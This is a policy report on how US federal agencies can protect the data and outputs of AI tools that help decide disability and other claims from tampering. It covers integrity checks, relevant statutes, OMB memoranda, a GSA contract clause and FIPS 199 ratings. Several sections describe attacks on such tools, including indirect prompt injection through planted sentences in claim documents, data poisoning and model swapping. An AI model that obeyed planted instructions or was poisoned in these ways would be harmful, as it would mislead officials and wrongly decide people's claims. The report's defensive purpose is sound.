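# Protecting the inputs and outputs of AI systems that inform federal decisions from tampering

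## What tampering means when an AI system informs a federal decision

Officials in US federal agencies decide millions of benefit claims, applications and cases every year, and many now use AI systems, which are software that takes in agency data and returns a summary, a score or a recommendation. In this arrangement, called decision support, the AI output informs the decision, and a human official makes it and is responsible for it. *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), a House Oversight Committee report on a bill that never became law, draws a similar distinction between "algorithmic informed" decisions, which the committee favored, and "algorithmic based" ones, which rely on AI alone.

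Tampering means changing the data an AI system depends on, or the output it returns, without authority. The person responsible might be an outside intruder, an employee, a contractor or someone with a stake in the case. The official using the system may then make the wrong decision without seeing any sign of the change.

### How widely agencies use AI

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 in the inventory that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published in April 2026. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) puts the growth since 2024 at 69 percent. *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (Government Executive, 2026) puts it at 105 percent, starting from a lower 2024 total. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 but told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed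 government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Many of the listed uses are still plans. *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026) puts the number in operation or on trial at 1,818.

It is harder to say how many of these inform decisions about people. The nearest official category is high-impact AI, OMB's term for uses whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses, about 12 percent of the total. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 of those, including one that summarizes clinical data. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes systems ranging from tools for patient care to ones that help process benefits. Brookings found that 17 uses at the Social Security Administration (SSA), about half the agency's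 list, support services and benefits processing.

The category probably leaves out many decision-support tools, because an agency can reason that a tool that only informs an official is not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". The government's personnel office has said that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the definition, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

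The inventory total is also too low. OMB exempts the Defense Department, which had 378 AI uses in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of the department. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies avoid listing many common commercial products individually unless the use is high-impact. An OMB official told a FedScoop audience that more than three quarters of the large agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An agency official who pastes a case file into a chatbot and asks for the main points is using decision support, even if the inventory doesn't list it.

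### The path of one piece of data

Suppose a federal office decides 40,000 disability claims a year. Each claim comes with 25 documents, so the office receives 1,000,000 documents a year, or about 4,000 every working day. An AI tool summarizes each claim file, retrieves passages from the office's policy manual and recommends a result to an official, who makes the decision.

The invented office is small compared with the real one. SSA processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). The tool also has a real counterpart. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a project of just under $2 million to give SSA's adjudicators real-time feedback and decision support, partly by flagging possible problems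 in the reasons they write for a decision.

One line in one of the million documents might be a physician's note that the claimant can stand for two hours in a working day. Someone who wants the claim to fail would prefer the note to say six hours.

The line originates at a clinic. A change made there, before the clinic sends anything, is the hardest for the office to find, because every later copy will match the altered one. AI may also have helped write the line. SSA sponsored a workshop at the National Academies (2026) on how medical providers' use of AI affects the integrity of their records and of the decisions based on them.

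The office receives the note at intake. At SSA this step can now take seconds or minutes, Robles (2026) reported in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*. If the note arrives as a scanned page, software converts the image to text. The AI tool then works from the text, while an official who opens the document sees the image. If someone changes only the text, the tool will use the altered version while the official still sees the correct one.

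The system stores both versions, along with a search index that it builds by cutting documents into short passages. When the tool needs material for a summary, it looks up stored passages from the claim file and the policy manual and gives them to the model, a step called retrieval. Deleting the physician's line from the index has nearly the same effect as deleting it from the note, because a passage that the search never returns cannot influence the summary.

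The software then assembles a prompt, the full text that goes into the model. It contains the retrieved passages and the office's standing instructions, such as "list every limit on standing or lifting". Someone with access can edit those instructions like any other data. A document can also contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction when it should be treated as data. This is called indirect prompt injection, and an attacker can do it without access to the office's systems.

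The model itself is a large file of numbers that a developer computes from training data. Someone could swap the file, or could corrupt the training data so that the model behaves wrongly (data poisoning). The National Security Agency and its US and allied partners point out in *AI Data Security* (2025) that models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Much of this stage may take place outside the agency. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72 percent of fully deployed AI uses with a reported developer.

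The AI system sends its output, a one-page summary with a recommendation, to the case system, which stores it and displays it beside the claimant's name. Someone could change "deny" to "allow" in transit, or make a change in the case system that attaches a sound summary to the wrong person. The official reads the page, may open some of the 25 documents, and then decides.

The path ends at the case file, which an appeals body or an auditor will consult. The file needs to hold the summary that the official saw. If the system generates a new summary whenever someone opens the case, or if someone edits the saved one afterwards, nobody can reconstruct what the decision was based on. Agencies sometimes also use officials' corrections to improve a model, and NSA advises protecting that feedback to the same standard as training data.

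### Integrity, and how to tell when it fails

Tampering damages integrity, which Congress defined in federal information security law as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction" (44 U.S.C. 3552, as reprinted by CustomsMobile). The definition also includes authenticity and nonrepudiation, which means that a person who sent or approved something cannot credibly deny it later. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary uses nearly the same words. The statute describes the activity of guarding, but practitioners mostly use "integrity" to mean that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the data and that it comes from its stated source. The US intelligence agencies' own definition, which NSA quotes, adds that data in motion must "verifiably" be free of unexpected change. On that reading, an office must be able to show that its data is intact.

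Integrity differs from accuracy. If the physician wrote "six" by mistake and the office preserved the note unchanged, the note has integrity but is wrong. If a clerk without authority then corrected it to "two", the note would become accurate but lose its integrity. NSA similarly cautions that provenance information attached to a file, which documents where the data came from and what anyone has done to it, does not by itself establish that the content is "true".

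The statute treats authenticity as part of integrity, but the two need different checks. A forged note from a clinic that does not exist can arrive exactly as the forger sent it, so a check for alterations would not catch it. Confidentiality is a separate aim and means keeping information from people with no right to it. A thief can breach confidentiality by copying the claim file without changing it, and an insider can change "two" to "six" in a genuine note without revealing anything to anyone. Encryption is the usual defense against the thief, but it does little to stop an insider whose account can open and edit the note.

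Integrity defenses provide either tamper resistance or tamper evidence. Tamper resistance makes unauthorized changes harder, for instance by limiting who can edit the policy manual. Tamper evidence makes unauthorized changes detectable even when nothing could prevent them, as a broken seal shows that someone has opened a medicine bottle. An office needs both, because resistance tends to fail against people who already have access, and evidence is useful only if someone checks it.

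Most tamper evidence for digital data relies on the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same note always yields the same hash, and changing "two" to "six" yields a completely different one. If the office uses a sound modern method, nobody knows a practical way to alter a document and keep its hash. The office can therefore hash the note at intake, hash it again just before the AI tool uses it, and compare the two. However, an intruder who can replace both the note and the stored hash leaves no mismatch. A digital signature addresses this weakness. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the note, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the note and whether it has been altered. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a changed note, so the signature is reliable only if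 the key is well protected. Neither technique can show whether the physician was right.

### The argument for protecting this data

One reason to take special care with AI inputs and outputs is that officials may read the tool's output instead of the underlying documents. The official in the example had 25 documents to read before the tool arrived and now has one page. If that page is wrong, the decision can go wrong even though the documents are sound. The more time the tool saves, the less of the file anyone reads. This argument is weak for an office where officials still read everything.

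Tampering also varies in how many claims it affects. An altered physician's note affects one of the year's 40,000 claims. An altered passage in the policy manual that bears on, say, 5 percent of claims affects 2,000 a year, or around 170 for each month it goes unnoticed. An altered standing instruction affects every claim, about 160 each working day. A misprinted paper manual could also mislead a whole office, but experienced staff who knew the old rule might have objected to the misprint, whereas a retrieval system will pass along whatever text it finds.

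A model's summary can also hide the change by removing the traces that altered paper files often carry, such as a page in a different typeface or a number that conflicts with a therapist's letter elsewhere in the file. The summary has the same tone whether the input said two hours or six, and it may omit the therapist's letter.

The last safeguard would be the claimant, who knows how long he or she can stand. But the claimant normally receives the decision without the summary behind it, and may not know that a summary existed. The House committee's bill would have had agencies tell people when AI had meaningfully informed a determination, and offer a review independent of the AI system where appropriate. Agencies now disclose little. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally by AI Analytics, lists a stated appeal process for only 16 uses. A blank entry does not prove that no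 appeal exists. Disability claimants can generally appeal the decision itself, but an appeal that starts from the same altered summary may repeat the error.

If this reasoning is correct, the office cannot count on a reader to notice tampering, so it needs checks on the data at the points where a change would do the most harm.

### Whether ordinary security and human review are enough

A skeptical security chief could reasonably reply that the office already controls who can log in and keeps backups and logs, as the law requires. Anyone able to alter the physician's note in storage could have misled a human reader ten years ago, so the AI tool did not create the weakness. An official decides every claim and can easily open the whole file. Money spent on fingerprinting a million documents can't be spent on passwords and software updates, where break-ins usually start. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*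 (2026) describes a case that fits this view. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker using commercial AI services reportedly broke into several devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. Basic precautions would probably have kept that attacker out.

Much of the reply is right, and NSA treats basic cybersecurity as the foundation for protecting AI data. But the reply assumes that ordinary controls work, and GAO's *DOGE* (2026) gives reason to doubt that. *DOGE* examines access by teams from the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House initiative that began in January 2025. Four agencies reported that these teams had access to more than 23 systems, and GAO could not determine the extent or level of that access from what the agencies supplied. At the Treasury bureau that runs federal payment systems, GAO had earlier found security and privacy controls only partly in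 place, and by September 2026 the bureau had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations. These findings are not evidence that anyone altered a record, but they do mean that Congress and the public cannot confirm that ordinary controls worked.

The reply also depends on officials having time to check. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staffing and contract cuts. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed at the same event. These are two officials' opinions about AI tasks in general, and they do not show how anyone reviews a disability claim. Experiments would be needed to learn whether a reviewer with enough time would spot a bad summary.

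An office could settle much of the dispute by testing a copy of its system. It would plant known changes at each stage of the path and count how many its existing controls and officials catch before a decision goes out. If they caught all 300 changes planted in the extracted text, the office could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 changes of that kind would slip through, and the skeptic would be right about that stage. If login controls worked but edits to the standing instructions went unnoticed, separate integrity checks would be hard to argue against. It would also help to have logs of how often officials open the documents behind a summary, and records of past incidents sorted by whether the person who made the change was an intruder or had a valid account.

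The comparison should include cost, which is mostly staff time, because one ordinary computer can easily compute a million hashes a year. If one document in a thousand failed its check for an innocent reason, such as software re-saving the file in a new format, staff would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms a year, or about four every working day.

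## What federal law, policy and contracts require

Two older laws, one on information security and one on privacy, protect the records of the disability office in the example, whether or not AI reads them. A 2020 executive order and two 2025 OMB memoranda add rules for AI. A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has added further requirements since October 2026. The Defense Department has additional duties under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026.

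These rules differ in force. A statute binds an agency outright, but a bill has no legal force unless it is enacted. An executive order or OMB memorandum binds agencies where it uses "must" or "shall", and is only advice where it uses "should" or "encouraged". A contract clause binds the company that signs the contract, so the clause protects an agency only if it is in the contract.

| Rule | Who it binds | What it reaches |
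|---|---|---|
| Federal Information Security Modernization Act | Agencies, including for data their contractors hold | Inputs and outputs |
| Privacy Act | Agencies that file records by person | Inputs and outputs in those files |
| Executive Order 13960 | Most civilian agencies | The AI application as a whole, with some words on tracing inputs and outputs |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies, outside national security systems | Mainly outputs, with monitoring for changes in data |
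| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Agencies that buy AI | What vendors may do with inputs and outputs |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, sections 1512 and 1513 | Defense Department | Mainly models and inputs |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Contractors selling certain AI under GSA contracts | Inputs and outputs |
| H.R. 7532, 118th Congress | Nobody, because the bill lapsed | Would have reached both |

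### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outperforms people, but the federal term also covers a tool that summarizes claim files.

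The new name doesn't change which tools the rules below cover. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), takes its definition of AI from the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. The main practical effect is that anyone searching for an agency's AI contracts or policies will need to try both terms.

### Security and privacy law

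The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 imposes the broadest duty. It makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting information against "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction" (44 U.S.C. 3554). Of these, "modification" is the most relevant to tampering. The duty covers information that an agency or its contractor collects or maintains, and systems that either of them runs for the agency.

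That wording covers nearly every step in the processing of the physician's note. The scanned page, the extracted text, the search index, the standing instructions and the finished summary are all information that the office maintains or a vendor maintains for it. The act applies to these even though it never mentions AI, so an agency lawyer who wants a legal basis for checking AI inputs and outputs can start with it.

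The act is much less specific about how much protection is enough. It requires protection "commensurate with the risk", and agencies use standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology to rate each system by the harm a failure could cause and choose controls to match. The act also requires an agency to test its security at least once a year and to undergo a separate independent evaluation. An agency could meet both requirements without testing how its AI tool responds to a false sentence planted in a claim file.

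The word "unauthorized" also leaves a gap. If a claimant submits a genuine letter that contains a hidden instruction to the model, the words on modification fit this attack poorly, because the claimant was entitled to submit a letter and nobody altered it afterwards. The office could still argue, perhaps correctly, that the letter caused an unauthorized use of its system.

The Privacy Act of 1974 also gives agencies duties to the people their records describe. It applies to records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or number, such as a disability office's claim files. The agency must protect these records against anticipated "threats or hazards to their security or integrity" that could cause substantial harm or unfairness (5 U.S.C. 552a). It must also keep records used in a determination accurate and complete enough to be fair to the person. A summary saved in a claim file would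 normally be one of those records.

Unlike the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, the Privacy Act gives individuals a remedy. A person can sue when an agency's failure to keep an accurate record leads to an adverse determination, but damages require proof that the agency acted intentionally or willfully. That is hard to prove if an intruder changed the record without the agency's knowledge. The act also protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents.

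### The 2020 executive order

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, sets principles for civilian agencies' use of AI. One requires agencies to ensure that their AI applications are resilient to "systematic vulnerabilities, adversarial manipulation, and other malicious exploitation". Of the rules that bind most civilian agencies, this principle comes closest to describing an attack on an AI system. It covers the application and doesn't distinguish between inputs and outputs, but an application that accepted altered claim files without checking them would hardly be resilient to manipulation.

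Under another principle in the order, the "relevant inputs and outputs" of particular AI applications should be well documented and traceable. Agencies have a lot of discretion because the order uses "should" and the qualifier "as appropriate and to the extent practicable". Traceability also helps mostly after tampering has happened. A record of which passages the model read would let the office find an altered one later, provided nobody could edit the record too.

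The order appears to still be in force. OMB relied on it throughout M-25-21 in April 2025, telling agencies to keep their use of AI "trustworthy, secure, and accountable, in accordance with Executive Order 13960". An agency that plans to cite the order should still check that no later one has revoked it. The order doesn't cover AI in defense or national security systems, or independent regulatory agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, though M-25-21 does cover those agencies.

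### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

M-25-21 applies its strictest requirements only to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to government services. An agency therefore has to first determine how its officials use the AI's summary or score.

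The memorandum presumes that AI used to decide requests for federal benefits is high-impact, but only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision, so the disability tool would not automatically qualify. According to a footnote, AI can be part of such a process without meeting the definition. A tool can still meet the definition when a human makes the final decision. An official who concludes that a tool on the presumed list falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasoning.

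The better test is probably how officials use the one-page summary. If they read it and rarely open the 25 documents behind it, the office would struggle to argue that the summary is not a principal basis for its decisions. That argument is much easier to make if officials read the whole file first and then use the summary to check for omissions.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that their high-impact uses of AI followed minimum practices. The practices require agencies to test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, keep suitable human oversight, offer people a human review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not follow them. But a chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and limited pilot programs need to follow the practices only where practicable. A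 pilot that handles real claims could therefore run with weaker protection than the finished tool.

Monitoring is the practice that does most to protect against tampering. Agencies must design it to detect changes to the AI system after deployment and "changes to the context of use or associated data". Changes to the system would include a swapped model or a rewritten standing instruction. Changes to associated data include an edited passage in the policy manual or a physician's note altered to read "six", so the requirement also covers inputs.

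But the memorandum doesn't specify how often an agency must check for changes or how small a change it must catch. The office could plausibly comply by comparing its approval rates every quarter. In the earlier example, an altered passage in the manual affected 2,000 claims a year, so with quarterly checks it could affect about 500 claims before anyone noticed. A quarterly check would almost certainly miss a single altered note. Comparing hashes before each use would catch either change at once, as long as the stored hashes were safe from tampering, but M-25-21 doesn't require this.

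The impact assessment must also summarize the data used to design, train, test and operate the AI, describe how the agency collected and prepared that data, and explain why it suits the purpose. A reviewer within the agency who wasn't involved in the development then examines the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs it. This should at least give the office a list of the data it depends on, but it doesn't show whether the data has changed since the assessment.

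The OMB memorandum's section on understanding AI risk lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI" among the factors that create risk, and gives the example of someone deliberately causing an AI to misclassify an input. But it excludes risks related to the privacy, security and confidentiality of data used to train an AI or as its input. OMB presumably meant to leave those risks to ordinary security rules, since the memorandum doesn't replace them. Still, an AI team could read the passage and conclude that it isn't responsible for dealing with altered inputs.

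The approval process makes it more likely that nobody checks whether an AI system's inputs have been tampered with. Before a federal system goes into use, a senior official must authorize it by formally accepting its security risk. Under M-25-21, accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate step, which may involve a different official and different paperwork. The security official might check who can log in to the document store but not how the model uses the documents, while the AI official might check the model's accuracy and assume that the documents are genuine. An agency can address this with little effort by having both officials state in writing who is responsible for the integrity of the inputs.

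Other useful parts of the memorandum are only advice. It encourages agencies, where practicable, to document the provenance of data used to "train, fine-tune, or operate" the AI they buy. The Government Publishing Office marks its copy of M-25-21 with a statement that nobody has altered the document since the office released it. The memorandum does not require agencies to provide similar assurance for the documents their AI tools read.

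### OMB's rules for buying AI

The companion memorandum, M-25-22, governs how agencies acquire AI. It directs them to include contract terms that keep vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic agency inputs or outputs without the agency's consent, and terms that keep the agency from becoming dependent on one vendor. The training restriction covers both inputs and outputs, but it addresses how vendors use the data, so a vendor could comply fully and still fail to notice that someone had changed a summary on its servers.

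M-25-22's terms on vendor dependence indirectly help protect integrity. An agency that can export its documents and outputs in a usable format can compare them with its own copies. The memo doesn't call for that comparison, so an agency that wants it should require it in the contract.

### Duties of the Defense Department

Section 1512 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address threats including "model tampering" and "adversarial prompt injection". These terms are more specific than any in the rules for civilian agencies. Model tampering involves the file that produces the outputs, while prompt injection arrives through the inputs. The list does not specifically mention altering an output after the model has produced it.

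Section 1513 directs the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to incorporate it into its contracts with suppliers. The framework must cover risks including data poisoning and tampering by an adversary.

Both sections order the department to make rules. They give an individual office nothing it can apply directly, such as a list of checks to run. The policy under section 1512 was due by mid-June 2026, within 180 days of the act becoming law in December 2025. It is unclear whether the department has published either that policy or the framework, so a defense office should ask the department's chief information officer for the current text. Civilian agencies have no duties under either section, but they could use the list of threats.

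### The GSA contract clause

GSA clause 552.239-7001 covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and most tools that summarize text. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency change its purchasing rules without formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a regulation, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). It took effect on October 19, 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large set of pre-negotiated contracts, on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

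An office that bought its tool before October, or under its own contract, may not have the clause, and can check by reading the contract.

The clause covers government data that goes into the LLM or comes out of it. The March draft already took this approach, and the law firm Jenner & Block listed prompts, instructions and source documents among its inputs. In the example, the claim file and the office's policy manual would be inputs and the one-page summary would be an output.

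The final definitions have exceptions that matter for tampering. Wiley reports that outputs no longer include "technical system-level generated information", which could cover some of the logs an investigator would need to determine when a summary changed. The clause also excludes the contractor's "Background Data" from outputs. Background Data now includes reference materials and knowledge bases that existed before the contract or that the contractor developed independently. A vendor's medical reference library may therefore fall outside the definition of government data, even if the tool retrieves passages from it that shape the recommendation.

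A new term, "government usage context", protects some usage records. It covers information that exists because the government used the LLM, if an outsider could learn from it how an agency operates or draw significant conclusions about work the agency hasn't made public. The definition does more to protect secrecy than integrity, so an agency that expects to investigate altered outputs should explicitly ask for the logs.

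The final clause lets hosting, support and maintenance companies access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and keep evidence that they and their subcontractors comply. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. The government may run automated assessments of the LLM's truthfulness, safety and other qualities, and may suspend use of the LLM at any time.

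These protections are worthwhile, and limiting access makes tampering harder. But none of them requires the contractor to show that a document reached the model unaltered, or that the summary on the official's screen is the one the model produced. An agency would need to add its own terms to require that, such as a requirement to hash each document on receipt and sign each output.

The reporting duty may also fail to cover tampering by outsiders. The June draft, as the law firm Venable (2026) described it, gave a contractor 72 hours to report an incident affecting the handling of government data and then required daily updates. A "material violation" of the clause is a different trigger. If an outsider breaks in and changes a summary, the contractor might say that it did not violate the clause. An agency should check that its contract requires a report of any unauthorized change, whoever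 made it.

#### The seven-day notice

A contractor must also tell the government within seven calendar days of a material change that materially increases bias in the outputs, weakens the model's safety guardrails, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. The duty covers changes the contractor knows about, which will mostly be changes it made itself. These notices still help against tampering, because an agency that knows when the contractor updated the model can distinguish expected shifts in the outputs from unexplained ones.

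In seven days, though, a disability office that handles about 160 claims every working day could decide 800 claims before learning that its tool's answers had become less truthful. The contractor also judges whether a change is material, and a change that seems trivial across all its customers could matter a great deal for disability claims.

In addition to this notice, the June draft would have required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before material changes, such as switching LLM providers or reducing data protection controls, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The advance notice would be far more useful to an office because it could test the replacement before any official relied on it. Agencies should check their own contracts for an advance notice requirement and add one if it is missing.

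#### What contractors objected to, and what GSA changed

GSA published the first draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026. The clause would have gone into all solicitations and contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It would have banned AI components from non-US companies and given the government a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". The June draft replaced the ban with a preference for LLMs from US companies and scaled back the license (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). It also covered only LLMs (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

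PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, still urged GSA to clarify the clause's scope further. GSA's final version excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It also expressly includes document and productivity tools with AI features. That addition matters for decision support because officials may well summarize a file with an assistant built into their word processor.

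The dispute most relevant to integrity was about subcontractors. The June draft set separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called perhaps the most significant change to the clause's structure. PSC considered these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote to GSA, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely agreed, and the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

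Andrews makes a fair practical point that a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't supervise how a federal contractor stores claim files. But someone can corrupt a model before the government ever uses it, and a developer that never handles government data now seems to have no duties under the clause. The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. An agency that worries about poisoned models will have to ask the prime contractor how it checked the model it chose.

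Much of the remaining argument was about politics. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the June draft carried that requirement into contracts. GSA removed most of this language and now asks for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change. The government can still assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that the new wording leaves officials some room to pressure a vendor. If an agency has a vendor adjust a model's answers for political reasons, integrity checks meant to catch tampering will not flag the change because it is authorized, and the officials who read the outputs may not know about it.

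### What no enacted rule yet requires

No enacted rule described here creates a separate duty to protect AI inputs and outputs from tampering. The security act covers unauthorized modification of any information, Executive Order 13960 covers manipulation of AI, and section 1512 names particular attacks but applies only to the Defense Department. A civilian agency has to combine the first two with M-25-21's monitoring requirement to reach roughly the same result.

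A government lawyer could argue that AI doesn't need a special rule, because "modification" already covers every file in the system and another rule would only add paperwork. That argument is persuasive for stored documents and saved summaries, but less so for a hidden instruction in a genuine letter or a vendor's reference library that the agency neither owns nor maintains. An agency can also satisfy general duties on paper by showing that it has login controls, without ever testing whether an altered note would get through.

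Technical guidance goes further than the law. The data security advice from the National Security Agency and its partners, for example, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for AI data, but civilian agencies do not have to follow it. An agency can make such advice binding on itself by writing it into a system's security plan, and on a vendor through the contract.

Congress has considered more direct legislation. H.R. 7532, the House Oversight Committee's bill in the 118th Congress, covered AI "used in connection with a Federal information system" and dealt with the integrity of the records that such systems use, produce or modify. Those records would have included the physician's note, the summary and any existing record that the AI changed. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. H.R. 8819 and S. 4656, in the 119th Congress, are only proposals, so agencies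 can't rely on them as authority. They will also lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

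## Mapping the data path and choosing controls

Federal rules require a civilian agency to protect its data in proportion to the risk, but the agency must work out where the risk lies. The disability office in the example can start by listing the points where someone could change its data. It can then rate the harm a change would cause and choose safeguards, which federal security staff call controls, to match.

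### Where data can change, and who can change it

The simplest way to build the list is to follow one real claim through the live system and write down every time a person or program stores, copies, converts or sends the data. System diagrams help, but they usually show the intended design and omit the temporary copies, test systems and vendor subcontractors added since.

For each entry, the office also needs to know which accounts can make changes there. Job titles are a poor guide to this because a contractor's maintenance account or an automated process may be able to alter more data than any official can.

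A claimant can change only their own submissions, but needs no access to the office's systems to do so. An outside data supplier, such as a clinic or a service that forwards medical records, controls documents before they arrive. Contractors may run the scanning, the search index or the model. An insider is an employee with a valid account. An intruder is an outsider who breaks in, often with an account stolen from one of the others, and can then do whatever that account allows.

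| Point | Who could change it | Claims one change could affect in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Document before it arrives | Claimant, data supplier, intruder at the supplier | 1, or thousands if someone alters a supplier's whole feed |
| Document in transit or at intake | Data supplier, scanning contractor, insider, intruder | Usually 1 |
| Text extracted from a scanned page | Contractor, insider, intruder | 1, or up to 40,000 through the conversion software |
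| Search index | Contractor, insider, intruder | 1 for a medical note, 12,000 for a common manual passage |
| Policy manual | Policy staff, contractor, intruder | 12,000 for a passage used in 30 percent of claims |
| Standing instructions to the model | Contractor, staff who administer the tool, intruder | 40,000 |
| Model file and training data | Developer, contractor, intruder at either | 40,000 |
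| Summary on its way to the official | Contractor, staff who run the case system, intruder | 1 to 40,000 |
| Saved summary in the case file | Insider, contractor, intruder | 1 |
| Officials' corrections, if the vendor trains on them | Insider, contractor, intruder | Up to 40,000 after the next model update |
| Stored hashes, signing keys and logs | Administrators, contractor, intruder | None directly, but a change here can hide any other |

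The manual passage in the earlier example was relevant to 5 percent of claims, but others are relevant to far more. If the tool retrieves the general rule on standing and lifting for 30 percent of claims, an altered copy would affect 12,000 claims a year, or 48 every working day, while an altered doctor's letter would affect only one claim. Other evidence settles many claims, so not all 12,000 would end in a wrong decision. If the passage decided one in ten of them, 1,200 people a year would get the wrong result.

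### Rating the harm

Agencies rate harm using NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. For each type of information, they separately estimate the damage from losing confidentiality, integrity, and availability (access to the data when needed).

A low rating means the loss would have a limited adverse effect on the agency or individuals. A moderate rating means a serious effect, such as the agency still doing its main work but much less effectively, or people suffering significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury. A high rating means a severe or catastrophic effect, such as major financial loss, loss of life, or the agency being unable to perform one of its primary functions.

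An altered doctor's letter could wrongly deny someone an income, which fits the moderate level. If the same decision also determined whether a seriously ill person had health coverage, the office could argue for the high level.

The policy manual shows why integrity can deserve a higher rating than confidentiality. If the office publishes its manual, there is no secret to lose, but an unauthorized change could still do great damage. In the standard's notation, one defensible rating is:

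SC policy manual = {(confidentiality, NOT APPLICABLE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

"SC" stands for security category. The high rating for integrity needs to be justified. Suppose the 1,200 wrong decisions were approvals that each cost $18,000 a year. The office would lose $21.6 million a year and might have to stop deciding claims while it reviewed the old ones. A manager could still prefer a moderate rating, because the office would be able to open files and issue decisions throughout. FIPS 199 sets no dollar thresholds, so the office should write down its reasons. It can't use good defenses to justify a lower rating, because the rating measures how much harm a loss would cause, not how likely the loss is.

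In NIST's examples, public information on an agency's web server has no confidentiality rating but a moderate integrity rating. Sensor readings that control a power plant's distribution system also have no confidentiality rating, but their integrity rating is high because equipment acts on them. Sensitive investigative files are rated high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity. An agency that rated its records before an AI tool began reading them should review their integrity ratings.

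For each objective, the system takes the highest rating of any information in it, a rule known as the high-water mark. If the claim files are rated moderate for all three objectives, the office's system would be moderate for confidentiality and availability but high for integrity, because the manual is rated high for integrity.

Under the standard's footnotes, information that runs the system, such as password files and cryptographic keys, needs protection to match the most critical user information it supports. The standing instructions and stored hashes probably belong in that group. The footnotes also don't require an agency to rate its programs separately, on the assumption that the information ratings already capture the worst case. A model is part program and part data, so an office could easily leave it unrated. Rating the model file as information in its own right would be safer.

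### Which points to protect first

The high-water mark gives one rating to the whole system, so the office can't use it to decide whether to start with the manual or the mailroom. To decide, the office needs to compare the points by reach, how easily someone could make the change, and how likely anyone is to notice.

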